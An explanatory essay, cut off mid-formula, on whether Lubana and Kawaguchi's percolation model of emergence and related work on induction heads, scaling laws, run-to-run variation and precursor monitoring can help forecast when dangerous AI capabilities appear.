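# What Kyogo Kawaguchi's percolation model implies for forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

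## Sudden capabilities and the experiment with an artificial language

Language models improve with scale, meaning more training data, larger models or more compute, and much of that improvement is gradual. Some abilities, though, seem to appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which a model performs at chance on a task up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Standard examples include multi-step reasoning and specialised coding. Emergence here means a sudden improvement at a task as scale increases, and the transition point is the amount of training at which that improvement begins.

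A developer would like to know where the transition point lies before training reaches it. Most abilities do little harm if they appear unexpectedly, but a dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or if the system acts on its own, such as breaking into computer networks. By the time a test reveals such an ability, the model already exists, thieves can try to steal it, and the developer's own staff may be using it. Security and safeguards take time to build, so a warning is most useful before the capability appears.

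The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, dated July 2025, already relies on developers being able to give some warning of this kind. Its text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the code agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by any of their existing models. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate. They also choose trigger points, such as amounts of training time or compute, at which they will run extra tests. The measure requiring the estimate does not specify a method.

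Even for small models, it is unsettled whether there is a good way to predict when a capability will appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that in *Pythia*, a public family of language models, the same capability can appear at different points in training depending only on the random seed. But Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted the timing for each run from a known change inside the model. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, based their predictions on the training data instead. They trained small models on an artificial language whose rules they had written, observed abilities appearing, and used percolation theory, which comes from physics, to predict how the transition point moves when the data change.

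Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Kyogo Kawaguchi are equal first authors, and their coauthors are Robert Dick and Hidenori Tanaka. Kawaguchi is a physicist at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and the University of Tokyo. According to RIKEN's *About the Lab*, Kawaguchi's group studies phase transitions, the development of living tissue and the packing of DNA. Lubana came to the subject through doctoral work that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*, looked for points where frameworks for regulating AI risk can fail, such as the sudden emergence of capabilities.

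Lubana and colleagues open the paper with the same concern, writing that risk regulation assumes people can anticipate what a system will be able to do. They offer their results as "a step towards" defining and predicting emergence, and call their goal "primarily demonstrative". The experiments involve no dangerous capabilities and no natural language. *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*, an earlier workshop paper by the same four researchers (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024), presented the theory as only qualitative.

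### A stricter definition

Lubana and colleagues complain that researchers have used "emergence" for sudden changes with different causes, and they propose a definition with three conditions. Performance must improve discontinuously on a task that needs the capability, several tasks must show such a jump at the same time, and the jumps must coincide with the model learning some regularity in the process that generates the data.

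The last two conditions are included because, when several tasks improve together, the model has probably just learned something they share. The paper's example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. When this ability appears, the model has learned that earlier text helps to determine what comes next, which is a regularity of natural language, and performance rises on many tasks that have little else in common. Strictly speaking, then, "what is emergent is the learning of a regularity", and an observer notices that learning through the new capability.

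This definition is narrower than the ordinary sense. If a model suddenly became able to do one harmful thing and no other task improved alongside it, the change would not meet the definition, though it would alarm the developer just as much. The definition also requires somebody to say what the regularity is, and Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave that notion informal. A regularity can be as fine as sensitivity to context or as coarse as the syntax of a whole language.

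The word "discontinuous" is also questionable. In the August 2024 version of the paper, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) required only "nonlinear" improvement, which is too weak, since hardly any learning curve is a straight line. "Discontinuous" is arguably too strong, because one of the three changes they report is a bend in a curve, not a jump, and performance climbs steadily after it. Complexity scientists also don't treat jumps as central to emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, describe it as the appearance of higher-level properties in a system of many parts, properties that a few effective variables can capture in place of the detailed mechanism.

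The main idea Lubana and colleagues take from physics is the order parameter, a measurement that shows whether a particular structure has formed. They illustrate it with a cooling substance. When a gas condenses into a liquid, its density jumps, so density distinguishes the two. Density is less useful for telling a liquid from a solid. When the liquid freezes, its particles settle into a regular crystal, and the relevant measurement is bond orientation, which records how far each particle's neighbours line up in the crystal's pattern. Each transition has its own order parameter, and a physicist who measured only density could miss the freezing.

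For a neural network, the corresponding measurement is a test of whether the model has learned a particular regularity. Someone who notices that a group of tasks improves together can guess what they share, build a test for it, and use that test on a separate training run to infer when the tasks will improve there. The inference depends on the guess being right. Lubana and colleagues avoided having to guess by building an artificial language whose regularities they knew in advance.

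### The language and the model

The language has a grammar and a set of type constraints. The grammar generates a sequence of parts of speech, and the words are filled in later. It starts with a symbol that expands into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, then keeps expanding these by choosing among permitted rules with fixed probabilities until only parts of speech remain. For example, a verb phrase becomes a linking verb with a descriptor ("is tall") with probability 0.4, a verb with a preposition and an object ("walked to the building") with probability 0.4, or two verb phrases joined by a conjunction with probability 0.2. Because a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind, sentences could grow without end, so Lubana and colleagues cap them at 75 tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

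A second procedure then fills in the words, following type constraints that determine which properties (descriptors or verbs) may appear with which entities (nouns). For example, the properties "walk" and "tall" can go with a man but not with a telephone. These rules form a bipartite graph, a network in which every link joins an entity to a property. Entities that share a set of valid properties form a concept class, such as humans.

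The English words are only for illustration. The actual vocabulary consists of labels such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496", so the model can learn which words belong together only from the sentences.

The standard setting has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among 10 classes with no overlap. Each class therefore has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, and the language as a whole has 1.62 million valid pairs. Lubana and colleagues randomly picked 15% of these pairs, or about 243,000, for the training data, so a given entity appears with only about 270 of its 1,800 valid properties. Two entities in the same class will still share some of the properties they appear with, and these shared properties are the only evidence that the entities belong together. A model that learns from this evidence can accept a valid pair that was not in its training data.

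Lubana and colleagues set the model three tasks:

- Free generation, 80% of the training data: produce a valid sentence from nothing.
- Unscrambling, 10%: put a shuffled sentence back in order. Larger language models had already shown sudden improvement on this task.
- Conditional generation, 10%: write a valid sentence that contains certain given words, for instance "man" and "walked".

The model is a tiny version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It has two blocks, each with two attention heads (the components that relate one token to others), and represents every token as a list of 128 numbers. Training runs for up to 100,000 steps, each using 128 newly generated strings. Strings almost never repeat, so the number of steps also measures how much data the model has trained on. The experiment therefore differs from "grokking", in which a network trains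 repeatedly on one fixed set of examples, fits them perfectly, and only much later begins to do well on new ones.

The main results are averages over three random seeds. The experiment keeps model size fixed, so the results cover only growth in data, although the definition also allows for emergence with model size.

### What the model learned, and when

The model learned grammar first, producing grammatical sentences after roughly 100 steps. By then its attention heads had also begun to reflect how a sentence divides into phrases. It was still poor at unscrambling and conditional generation, but one measure of unscrambling, the share of tokens it put in the right position, began to rise just as the grammar improved.

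At about 1,000 steps the model learned the relative type constraints, the rules for verbs that determine who can perform an action and on what. Its accuracy on these constraints rose from essentially zero to perfect just as grammaticality first reached its maximum. Shortly afterwards, performance on unscrambling and conditional generation jumped as well. When Lubana and colleagues separated the test sentences by type, they found that the gain came from sentences built around a verb, which require only knowledge of the grammar and the verb rules. This is the clearest case in the paper of what the definition describes, because the model learned a shared regularity and soon afterwards improved on two different tasks.

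The descriptive type constraints, the rules for which descriptors an entity can have, took far longer to learn. During the verb phase, accuracy on them was slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, since there are ten classes and a random descriptor suits the entity one time in ten. Accuracy began to climb from about 15% only after on the order of 10,000 steps, then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching 30–35%. Unscrambling and conditional generation improved after a slight delay. The change is real but modest, as about two in three checks still failed at the end.

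The jumps could be an artefact of scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities are a mirage of this sort. An all-or-nothing score stays at zero while a model gets steadily closer to the right answer, and then jumps, whereas a score that gives partial credit would have shown smooth progress. Lubana and colleagues reply that partial credit has to fit the task. If the right answer to a sum is 21, a score that compares digits one at a time rates 11 and 22 as equally close, though 22 is the better answer.

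Their own runs also show that scoring did not create the transitions, at least in this language. The training loss, a continuous measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, drops at the phase boundaries when plotted for each task separately. The transitions can still be hard to see. The later improvement in per-token accuracy on unscrambling shows up only on a magnified plot, and the total loss is smoother than the losses on individual tasks because it averages over them. A developer who watched only the total loss might well notice nothing when the model began to learn the descriptive constraints.

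Lubana and colleagues also take the figure of 30–35% as proof that the model had stopped relying on memory. About a quarter of the sentences describe an entity, so in 10,000 steps of 128 strings the model reads some 320,000 descriptive sentences. If it needs to see a pair four times to remember it, it can have memorised at most 80,000 pairs, about 5% of the 1.62 million valid ones. Guessing adds 10%, so the expected accuracy is 15%, which is what they observed just before the curve turned. If two sightings were enough, the expected accuracy would be 20%. The data never contain more than 15% of the valid pairs, however long training continues, so perfect memory plus guessing would reach only about 25%. (The formula in the paper has "max" where only "min" gives these results.) A model that reaches 30% or more must therefore be accepting pairs it has never seen, presumably because it has inferred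 which entities and properties belong to the same class.

However, the counting assumes that every check tests a pair drawn at random from all the valid ones. In free generation the model chooses the pair itself, so a model that favoured pairs it remembered would pass more often than the formula allows. Lubana and colleagues have other evidence that the model has learned the classes, since it rates sentences that combine an entity with another class's properties as much less likely than correct ones. The most direct test would score the model only on valid pairs missing from the training data. Still, the ceiling fits the plateau at 15% well, and a change from remembering pairs to inferring classes is a reasonable explanation of why the curve turns where it does.

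## How the transition point is computed from the data

Lubana and colleagues treat training as a process that gradually adds links to a network. They use this to explain the last of the three changes, when the model starts to accept descriptors it has never seen with an entity. At first, no entity is linked to any property. Each sentence that describes an entity with a property adds a link between the two, unless one already exists. Percolation theory studies how such networks become connected as links appear at random, and it gives the number of links at which one large connected cluster begins to form.

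### From links to inferences

A chain of links between entities and properties can make up for a missing link. Suppose the training data mention a walking man, a stoic man and a walking lawyer, but never a stoic lawyer. The man and the lawyer both walk, which is some reason to think they belong to the same class and that a lawyer can be stoic too.

Lubana and colleagues put this example into a matrix, D, with a row for each entity and a column for each property. An entry is 1 if the data contain the pair and 0 otherwise. Multiplying D by its transpose, Dᵀ, counts the properties that any two entities share. Multiplying the result by D links each entity to the properties of the entities that share something with it. The table gives each entry of D, followed by the corresponding entry of (DDᵀ)D.

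| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Telephone | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Each new number counts the routes between two words in the network, and it matters only whether that number is zero. The entry for lawyer and stoic has become 1 because one route connects them, from lawyer to walk to man to stoic. The entry for lawyer and ring is still zero, and would stay zero however many times the multiplication was repeated, because no route connects them. Each repetition, or hop, allows routes two links longer, so n hops cover routes of up to 2n + 1 links.

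The matrix describes which inferences the data could support. Lubana and colleagues don't claim to have found this multiplication inside the transformer.

### The threshold

With few links, the network consists of many small clusters. As links accumulate, the clusters merge. At a link density called the percolation threshold, one cluster begins to grow into the giant component, which eventually covers a large share of the nodes.

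*Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (Newman, Strogatz and Watts, 2001) derives the threshold for bipartite graphs, using film actors and their films as the example. A search starts from one actor, goes to that actor's films, then to the other actors in those films, and so on. The threshold is the point where each actor reached leads on average to one new actor. Below it the search soon dies out, and above it the search can spread through much of the network.

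To find that average, let k be the number of links a node has. A search is more likely to arrive at a node with many links, and it has already used one of them on arrival. The average number of onward links is therefore ⟨k(k−1)⟩/⟨k⟩, where the angle brackets denote an average over all nodes of that kind. Now suppose that each possible link is present with probability p. Going from one entity to the next takes two links, so the factor p enters twice. Setting the product to one and solving for p gives the general formula in Lubana and colleagues' appendix, with subscript 1 for entities and 2 for properties:

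p_c = √( ⟨k⟩₁⟨k⟩₂ / (⟨k(k−1)⟩₁⟨k(k−1)⟩₂) )

Here k counts the possible links, before chance removes some. In the simplest case, any of the |E| entities can go with any of the |K| properties, so each entity has |K| possible links and each property has |E|. The formula then reduces to p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|). Since there are |E||K| possible pairs, the threshold comes at about √(|E||K|) links.

The derivation ignores closed loops, which are rare while the network is sparse. Blasiak and Durrett, in *Random Oxford Graphs*, prove the corresponding threshold result for a closely related kind of random bipartite graph. Below the threshold, the largest cluster grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Above it, there is one giant component, and every other cluster still grows only logarithmically. The transition can be blurred in a small network. Blasiak and Durrett remark that a giant component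 is hard to recognise in their 49-node graph linking matching human and elephant chromosomes, even though the graph is well above the threshold. A concept class in the artificial language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the transition is probably somewhat blurred there too.

Lubana and colleagues then assume that training adds links at a steady rate, which is reasonable while most sentences contain a new pair. They also posit that the model begins to generalise when the network crosses the threshold. Together, these assumptions imply that the transition point grows in proportion to √(|E||K|). If the number of entities stays fixed, the scaling exponent for properties is 0.5, so four times as many properties should double the training needed.

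### The test

To check the exponent, Lubana and colleagues trained models on versions of the language with 14,800 to 38,800 properties, in increments of 1,600. They plotted each model's performance against the number of training steps divided by a power of the number of properties. With the right exponent, all the curves should turn at the same place.

As predicted, the turning points for the descriptive constraints lined up at an exponent of 0.5. They lined up at the same exponent with 1,800 entities instead of 900, and with two classes instead of ten. The number of descriptors did not affect when the model learned the verb rules, which also fits the prediction because those rules don't depend on that number.

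For unscrambling, the transition point instead followed an exponent of about 1.5, which rose to about 2 with 1,800 entities. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either number, but they suggest that the model must also learn how to unscramble, and that this interacts with the complexity of the language. Some of their other measurements support the idea that the model acquires class knowledge first. During unscrambling, the transition point for the rank the model gives to a valid descriptor among all possible next words still follows an exponent of roughly 0.5, although the exponent for accuracy on the task is 1.5.

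The difference matters for forecasting because a developer usually cares about the task. With four times as many properties, a model would need twice as much training to start learning the classes, but eight times as much for unscrambling, or sixteen times as much if the exponent is 2. Only the doubling comes from percolation theory.

Even the successful part of the test is fairly weak. The largest language has only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so an exponent of 0.5 moves the transition point by a factor of 1.6. Lubana and colleagues also judged the alignment from plots. They could not measure the size of the largest cluster inside a neural network, so they used substitutes such as accuracy. The curves for these substitutes can differ in height between languages, so they sometimes also rescaled the vertical axis. For one substitute, the average probability of a valid descriptor,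 the rescaled curves aligned best with an exponent between 0.5 and 1.0. Lubana and colleagues settled on a value near 0.5 after looking at the same curves without vertical rescaling.

They used a fitting procedure to locate the transition points only for the unscrambling task. They fitted two straight segments to each curve and took the point where the segments met as the transition point. This gave an exponent of 1.4, close to their visual estimate.

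The formula also implies that doubling the number of entities should delay the transition by a factor of about 1.4. The runs with 1,800 entities could have tested this, but the analysis rescales only by the number of properties.

### Where the threshold falls

Lubana and colleagues claim proportionality but do not say at which training step the transition should occur. Their settings are enough to calculate that step, and the calculation below is not in their paper.

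With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is √(900 × 18,000), or about 4,025 links. Dividing these into ten classes doesn't change the total, because each class needs about 402 links. Each training step includes roughly 32 descriptive sentences. If one sentence is enough to make a link, the network crosses the threshold near step 126.

Step 126 is far too early, because the model has only just learned to write grammatical sentences by then. Lubana and colleagues put the change in descriptive accuracy at around 10,000 steps in their main text, although an appendix caption gives a range of 1,000 to 7,000 depending on the number of properties. By step 10,000, the data would have supplied about 178,000 different links, or about 44 times the threshold.

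A pair may have to appear in training several times before it counts as a link. Lubana and colleagues assume four appearances when they estimate how much the model could have memorised. Suppose a link needs R appearances, and that appearances follow a Poisson distribution over the 243,000 pairs the training data can contain. While most pairs have appeared only rarely, the number with at least R appearances grows as the Rth power of the average number of appearances per pair. The number of available pairs grows in proportion to |E||K|, while the threshold number of links grows only as the square root of |E||K|. In this sparse limit, the training time needed to reach the threshold therefore grows as |E||K| to the power 1 − 1/(2R).

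| Sightings needed for a link | Step at which the threshold falls | Exponent for properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 126 | 0.5 |
| 2 | about 1,470 | 0.73 |
| 4 | about 7,300 | 0.85 |

The last two exponents are slightly below the sparse-limit values of 0.75 and 0.875 because the sparse approximation is no longer exact there. With four sightings, the threshold falls at a plausible step, but the exponent no longer matches the 0.5 that Lubana and colleagues report. Over their range of languages, an exponent of 0.85 would move the transition point by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.6 for an exponent of 0.5. The smaller shift seems to fit their plots better, though the difference is hard to judge by eye on curves that bend gradually.

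Limits on the model's reasoning cause a similar problem. As Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, the match with percolation is exact only if the model can follow chains of any length. If it could make only one hop, an entity would reach only properties three links away. By the same kind of counting, with one sighting per link, these chains would not cover most of a class until the network had about 30,000 links, near step 1,000. The exponent would then be about two-thirds.

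*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, states the percolation model as an equivalence: a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. Because the regularities must be learned, the relevant pairs are those a model has absorbed and can use, but a developer can directly count only the pairs in the training data. Other experiments suggest that this gap can be large. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that copying learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) can make a capability appear there. The earlier model had evidently learned much of what it needed but could not yet use it.

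Forecasting the transition point requires at least one observed transition for calibration. If the transition came at 10,000 steps with 18,000 properties, then with 72,000 properties an exponent of 0.5 would put it at 20,000 steps, and an exponent of 0.85 would put it at about 32,000. One observation can't determine which exponent is right. It may also give an imprecise baseline if timing varies between runs, although Lubana and colleagues saw little variation across their three seeds.

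### A continuous transition

In this kind of percolation, the giant component's share of nodes rises from zero at the threshold without a jump. Just above the threshold, the share grows as (p − p_c)^β, and Lubana and colleagues derive β = 1, so the growth there is linear. Newman and colleagues' formula, applied to the proportions of the artificial language, gives a giant component with about 3% of the entities when there are 1% more links than at the threshold, about 28% when there are 10% more, and about 95% when there are twice as many. These figures are for a very large network, and a class of 90 entities would follow them only roughly.

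Physicists call this a second-order transition, and Lubana and colleagues use the same term. Their theory therefore predicts the bend they observed for the descriptive constraints, rather than the "discontinuous" improvement their definition requires. *Percolation Critical Exponents in Scale-Free Networks*, by Cohen, ben-Avraham and Havlin, shows that β can exceed 1 when a few nodes have very many links, which makes the onset even more gradual. This pattern of links is closer to the uneven word frequencies of real text.

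The theory describes what happens after the transition less well. If four sightings make a link, doubling the training after the threshold would put about four-fifths of all valid pairs in a single cluster in each class. The model's accuracy reached only 30–35% after roughly ten times as much training. This doesn't refute the theory, because accuracy is not the same as cluster size, but percolation is little help in predicting how good the model will be once it starts to improve.

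A continuous transition could give some warning, because the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen entity grows without limit as the number of links rises toward the threshold. For a network like this one, Newman and colleagues' formula gives an average of 1.3 entities at half the threshold number of links, 5 at 90% and 50 at 99%, although in a class of 90 entities the rise would level off sooner. In principle, a developer could watch this average climb while the model's accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor.

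Lubana and colleagues do not test the idea. The average computed from the training data would peak near step 126, long before the model changed. Computing it from what the model has learned would require measuring clusters inside the network, which Lubana and colleagues had no way to do. The warning would also be short. If four sightings make a link, the average would pass five entities when training was already about 97% of the way to the threshold.

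## What carries over to models trained on natural language

Lubana and colleagues predicted the exponent of 0.5 for a language in which they controlled everything the calculation needs: the regularity, the number of possible links, the probability of each link and the rate at which training supplied them. They could also test the model automatically, using a parser to check the grammar and the list of valid pairs to check the type constraints.

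Natural text comes with no such list. Every word in the artificial language is a single token with a single role, but natural text can express the same link in many ways. For example, "the attorney kept her composure" describes a stoic lawyer without using the words "stoic" or "lawyer". To count links in real text, a developer would need to recognise paraphrases and decide how finely to divide entities and properties. Those choices would affect the count and therefore the forecast.

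Unlike the artificial classes, real ones also share properties. A lawyer and a telephone can both be old or expensive. One shared property is enough to join two clusters, so a model that treated every connected pair as valid would accept that a lawyer can ring. A model trained on natural language has to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. Lubana and colleagues point out that in a standard mathematical model of this problem, the threshold for detecting the groups scales in the same way as the percolation threshold. An exponent of 0.5 is therefore plausible for overlapping classes too, but their experiments don't test it.

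The experiments also leave out several ways large models gain abilities. The threshold formula has no term for model size, which Lubana and colleagues kept fixed, so it can't explain an ability that appears only in larger models trained on the same text. Repeating text, which they also avoided, would add no new pairs, though it might help a model learn pairs it had already seen. The theory applies even less to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, because the model's own attempts determine what it learns from and there is no fixed set of links to count.

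### Common and rare words

Word frequencies in natural text are very uneven. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation, the second most frequent word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. This unevenness can lower the threshold, because the general threshold formula has the average of k(k − 1) in its denominator, where k is a node's number of possible links. A few nodes with very many links raise this average. If the distribution of k has a heavy enough tail, the average grows without limit as the network gets larger, and the threshold falls toward zero.

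A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what uneven frequencies could do to a forecast. Suppose that every pair in a class is valid, and that each descriptive sentence picks an entity with probability w and, independently, a property with probability v. The search argument behind the original formula then puts the threshold at about

N_c ≈ 1/√(Σw² · Σv²)

sentences, where the sums run over all the entities and all the properties. With equal frequencies this is √(|E||K|), as before. The table gives estimates for a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the size in the main experiment, after allowing for repeated pairs.

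| | Equal frequencies | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences needed to reach the threshold | about 400 | about 30 |
| Sentences needed for half the properties to appear | about 1,250 | about 3,900 |
| Effect of four times as many properties on the threshold | 2 times later | 1.2 times later |
| Effect of four times as many properties on the half-way point | 4 times later | 4.7 times later |

When some words are much more common than others, a small cluster of common words connects almost at once, and rare words join it over a long period. This makes the change much more gradual, and the exponent depends on which words the test uses. An exponent of 0.5 would overstate the delay for common words and understate it for rare ones. Rare words probably matter more for a dangerous capability, because it is likely to draw on specialised material.

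Theories from around 2024 that link skills to pieces of text, instead of entities to properties, have a similar problem. Their thresholds depend on how many skills each piece of text involves and how unevenly the skills are spread, but researchers have not agreed on a list of skills to count.

### Predictions on ordinary text

Lubana and colleagues suggest studying Pythia next, a set of language models with public training checkpoints. They would look for the regularities behind abilities that emerge during training, then test whether those regularities predict when the abilities emerge. They propose starting with abilities that, like the one they studied in an artificial language, require a model to combine pieces of knowledge in new ways.

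Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predicted the timing of one well-studied change. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and "Ada" appears again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely. These heads form abruptly and contribute to in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, and added Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. They varied the batch size B, the number of passages in each training update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each passage. Induction heads began to form after about

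N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives a transition point for models trained on natural language, but it doesn't behave like percolation. Under the formula, a model trained with batches four times as large needs 2.4 times as much text to reach the transition. If only the number of links mattered, it would need the same amount of text and a quarter as many updates. The timing for induction heads therefore depends on how the model is updated as well as on how much text it has been trained on.

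The formula's predictions can also be well off despite the high correlation, because the observed values span such a wide range. For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the formula predicts that induction will emerge at about 0.8 billion tokens. When Howe measured five sets of public Pythia checkpoints, induction was almost absent at 1.07 billion tokens and strong at 2.1 billion. The prediction is therefore too early by a factor of at least 1.3, and possibly as much as 2.6.

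The text's content more clearly affected whether induction heads formed than when they formed. Aoyama and colleagues kept batch and context size fixed and changed the share of passages that contained a repeated word pair. With more repetition, the heads strengthened faster once they had begun to form. They also tended to form earlier, but that correlation (−0.64) was not statistically significant.

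In 60 more small models, Aoyama and colleagues controlled how often the first word of an earlier pair came up again and how reliably the second word followed it. When such recurrences made up 10% of the tokens, induction heads formed if the second word followed 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, however often the first word recurred. This threshold separates texts that produce induction heads from texts that don't, but it can't be used to predict when the heads will form.

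Text statistics can also predict how fast a model's overall loss falls as its training data grow. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that words further apart are more weakly correlated. In a small data set, random noise hides the weak correlations, so a model can use only nearby words. With more data, it can also use more distant words.

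If the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^−β, and the noise in P tokens of data falls as 1/√P, the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Each extension of that distance reduces the uncertainty about the next token, which approaches its minimum as n^−γ. Combining the two rules gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)),

where the excess loss is the part that more data could still remove. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both values were consistent with the loss curves of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained. They mean that ten times as much data would remove about 35% of the excess loss on the stories and 28% on the articles.

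Cagnetta and colleagues fitted no parameters to the curves they predicted. But they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because direct counting is infeasible for long passages. They also tested the theory only up to usable distances of a few tens of tokens.

In the theory, a model crosses a series of small thresholds as its training data grows, because the data needed to use words n tokens back grows as n^(2β). On TinyStories, doubling the distance takes about 3.4 times as much data. This could help predict when an ability will appear if we knew how far back the words it depends on are. The overall loss averages over all distances and falls smoothly, so its predicted exponent can't be used to forecast when a particular ability will appear.

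The most direct link between percolation and a large language model comes from a study with Lubana among its lead authors, *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). Park, Lee and colleagues placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid, then prompted Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, with the words listed along a random walk between neighbours. They measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to valid next steps. Accuracy rose slowly as the prompt got longer, then much faster beyond a critical length, which grew as a power of the grid size. Shortly before this faster rise, the model's internal representations of the words had come to match the layout of the grid.

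Park and colleagues offer percolation as "a possible framework" for this result but call the analogy "still loose". Their graphs were small, and they estimate that a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100. A more basic problem is that the links along a random walk always form one connected path, so a longer prompt doesn't merge separate clusters as percolation requires. They sampled pairs independently when they arranged the words in a ring, but a ring forms a large cluster only when nearly every link is present. The experiment does show a predictable transition in a model trained on natural language, but the transition occurs as the prompt gets longer, without further training.

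### Variation between runs

A formula based on data and training settings gives the same transition point for every run that shares them, but runs differ because each starts from different random weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* covers five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. The researchers gave the models short tasks, such as copying a string or continuing a numbered list, and found the first checkpoint at which the most likely next token was correct. On the copying task, some seeds of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average.

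The same paper cites evidence that training runs at a fixed model size often either solve a task reliably or fail completely, and that the share that succeed grows with size. A developer who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success rose gradually. A forecast for one run should be a probability, even if the forecaster knows exactly when the capability appears on average.

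The effect of model size seems to conflict with the results of Aoyama and colleagues, who found none. However, they measured when a single head began to attend to the right earlier token, whereas copying the string depended on several heads. Some of the scatter in the Pythia results may also come from using only one prompt for each task, since the researchers found that different prompts for the same task had different transition points.

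For induction alone, the runs differ less. Aoyama and colleagues found little variation across three seeds in each of six configurations. Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings on a synthetic language, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a developer who knew the settings would still face a 1,750-step window in which it could appear.

### Monitoring a single run

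Howe narrowed that window by looking for a precursor, a measurable change inside a model that comes before a capability and is needed for it. The precursor of induction is an attention head that attends to the previous token. To predict "Lovelace" after the second "Ada", the model must have recorded that "Lovelace" followed the first "Ada", and the previous-token head provides that record.

The 30 runs formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head formed a median of 975 steps before the transition, about 15% of the time to the transition. Howe then used half the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, which contained the transition in all 15 other runs. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median lead of only 50 steps.

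A monitor must also avoid false alarms, so Howe trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these 15 runs set off an alarm. Howe then built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without induction. The precursor was necessary for induction, but it also formed for other reasons, and on its own it raised false alarms in all 10 runs in which induction was blocked. Howe eliminated these by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint. In the 10 runs that did acquire induction, the combined signal still gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

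The lead time between alarm and transition also depended on the training settings, growing to about 2.3 times its former length when Howe halved the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) or the batch size. The alarm's relative timing was more stable. Across 80 runs, it typically came 84% of the way to the transition. Howe turned this into a rule that the transition falls between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time, which held in all five runs at a new learning rate. If an alarm came on day 50 of a run with a constant pace, the transition would be expected roughly 6 to 18 days later.

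In models trained on natural language, Howe could confirm only the order of events. The previous-token head formed before induction in seven sets of public checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. Testing whether the head predicts differences between runs would require several seeds and closely spaced checkpoints. Pythia now has ten seeds for some sizes, but its checkpoints skip from step 512 to step 1,000, and induction formed between those two steps in the models Howe examined.

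Before a run begins, a developer could use text statistics and training settings to estimate when a typical run would reach a transition, and plan closer testing around that time. Only measurements during the run can show whether it is ahead of the estimate, behind it, or failing to learn the ability at all. Both methods worked best for induction, where researchers already knew which patterns in the text mattered and which attention head forms first. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models have only one run to learn from and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

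## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from scaling trends

Developers who know of no precursor can still extrapolate from earlier models. A forecaster plots those models' results against compute, training loss or release date, fits a curve, and extends it to the level of ability that matters. Developers choose the compute for a run in advance, so a curve against compute can give an estimate for a particular model before training starts. A curve against loss requires the forecaster to predict the loss first, but it can put models with different designs on one scale. Release dates are public, and a curve fitted to them gives a calendar date directly. However, it combines the effects of larger runs, better data and new training methods, and assumes that progress from all three together will continue at the same pace.

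Forecasting from scaling trends does not require knowing what a model has learned, so it is much easier than forecasting from the percolation model. However, the trends give the forecaster no independent reason to expect the curve to continue.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

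P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

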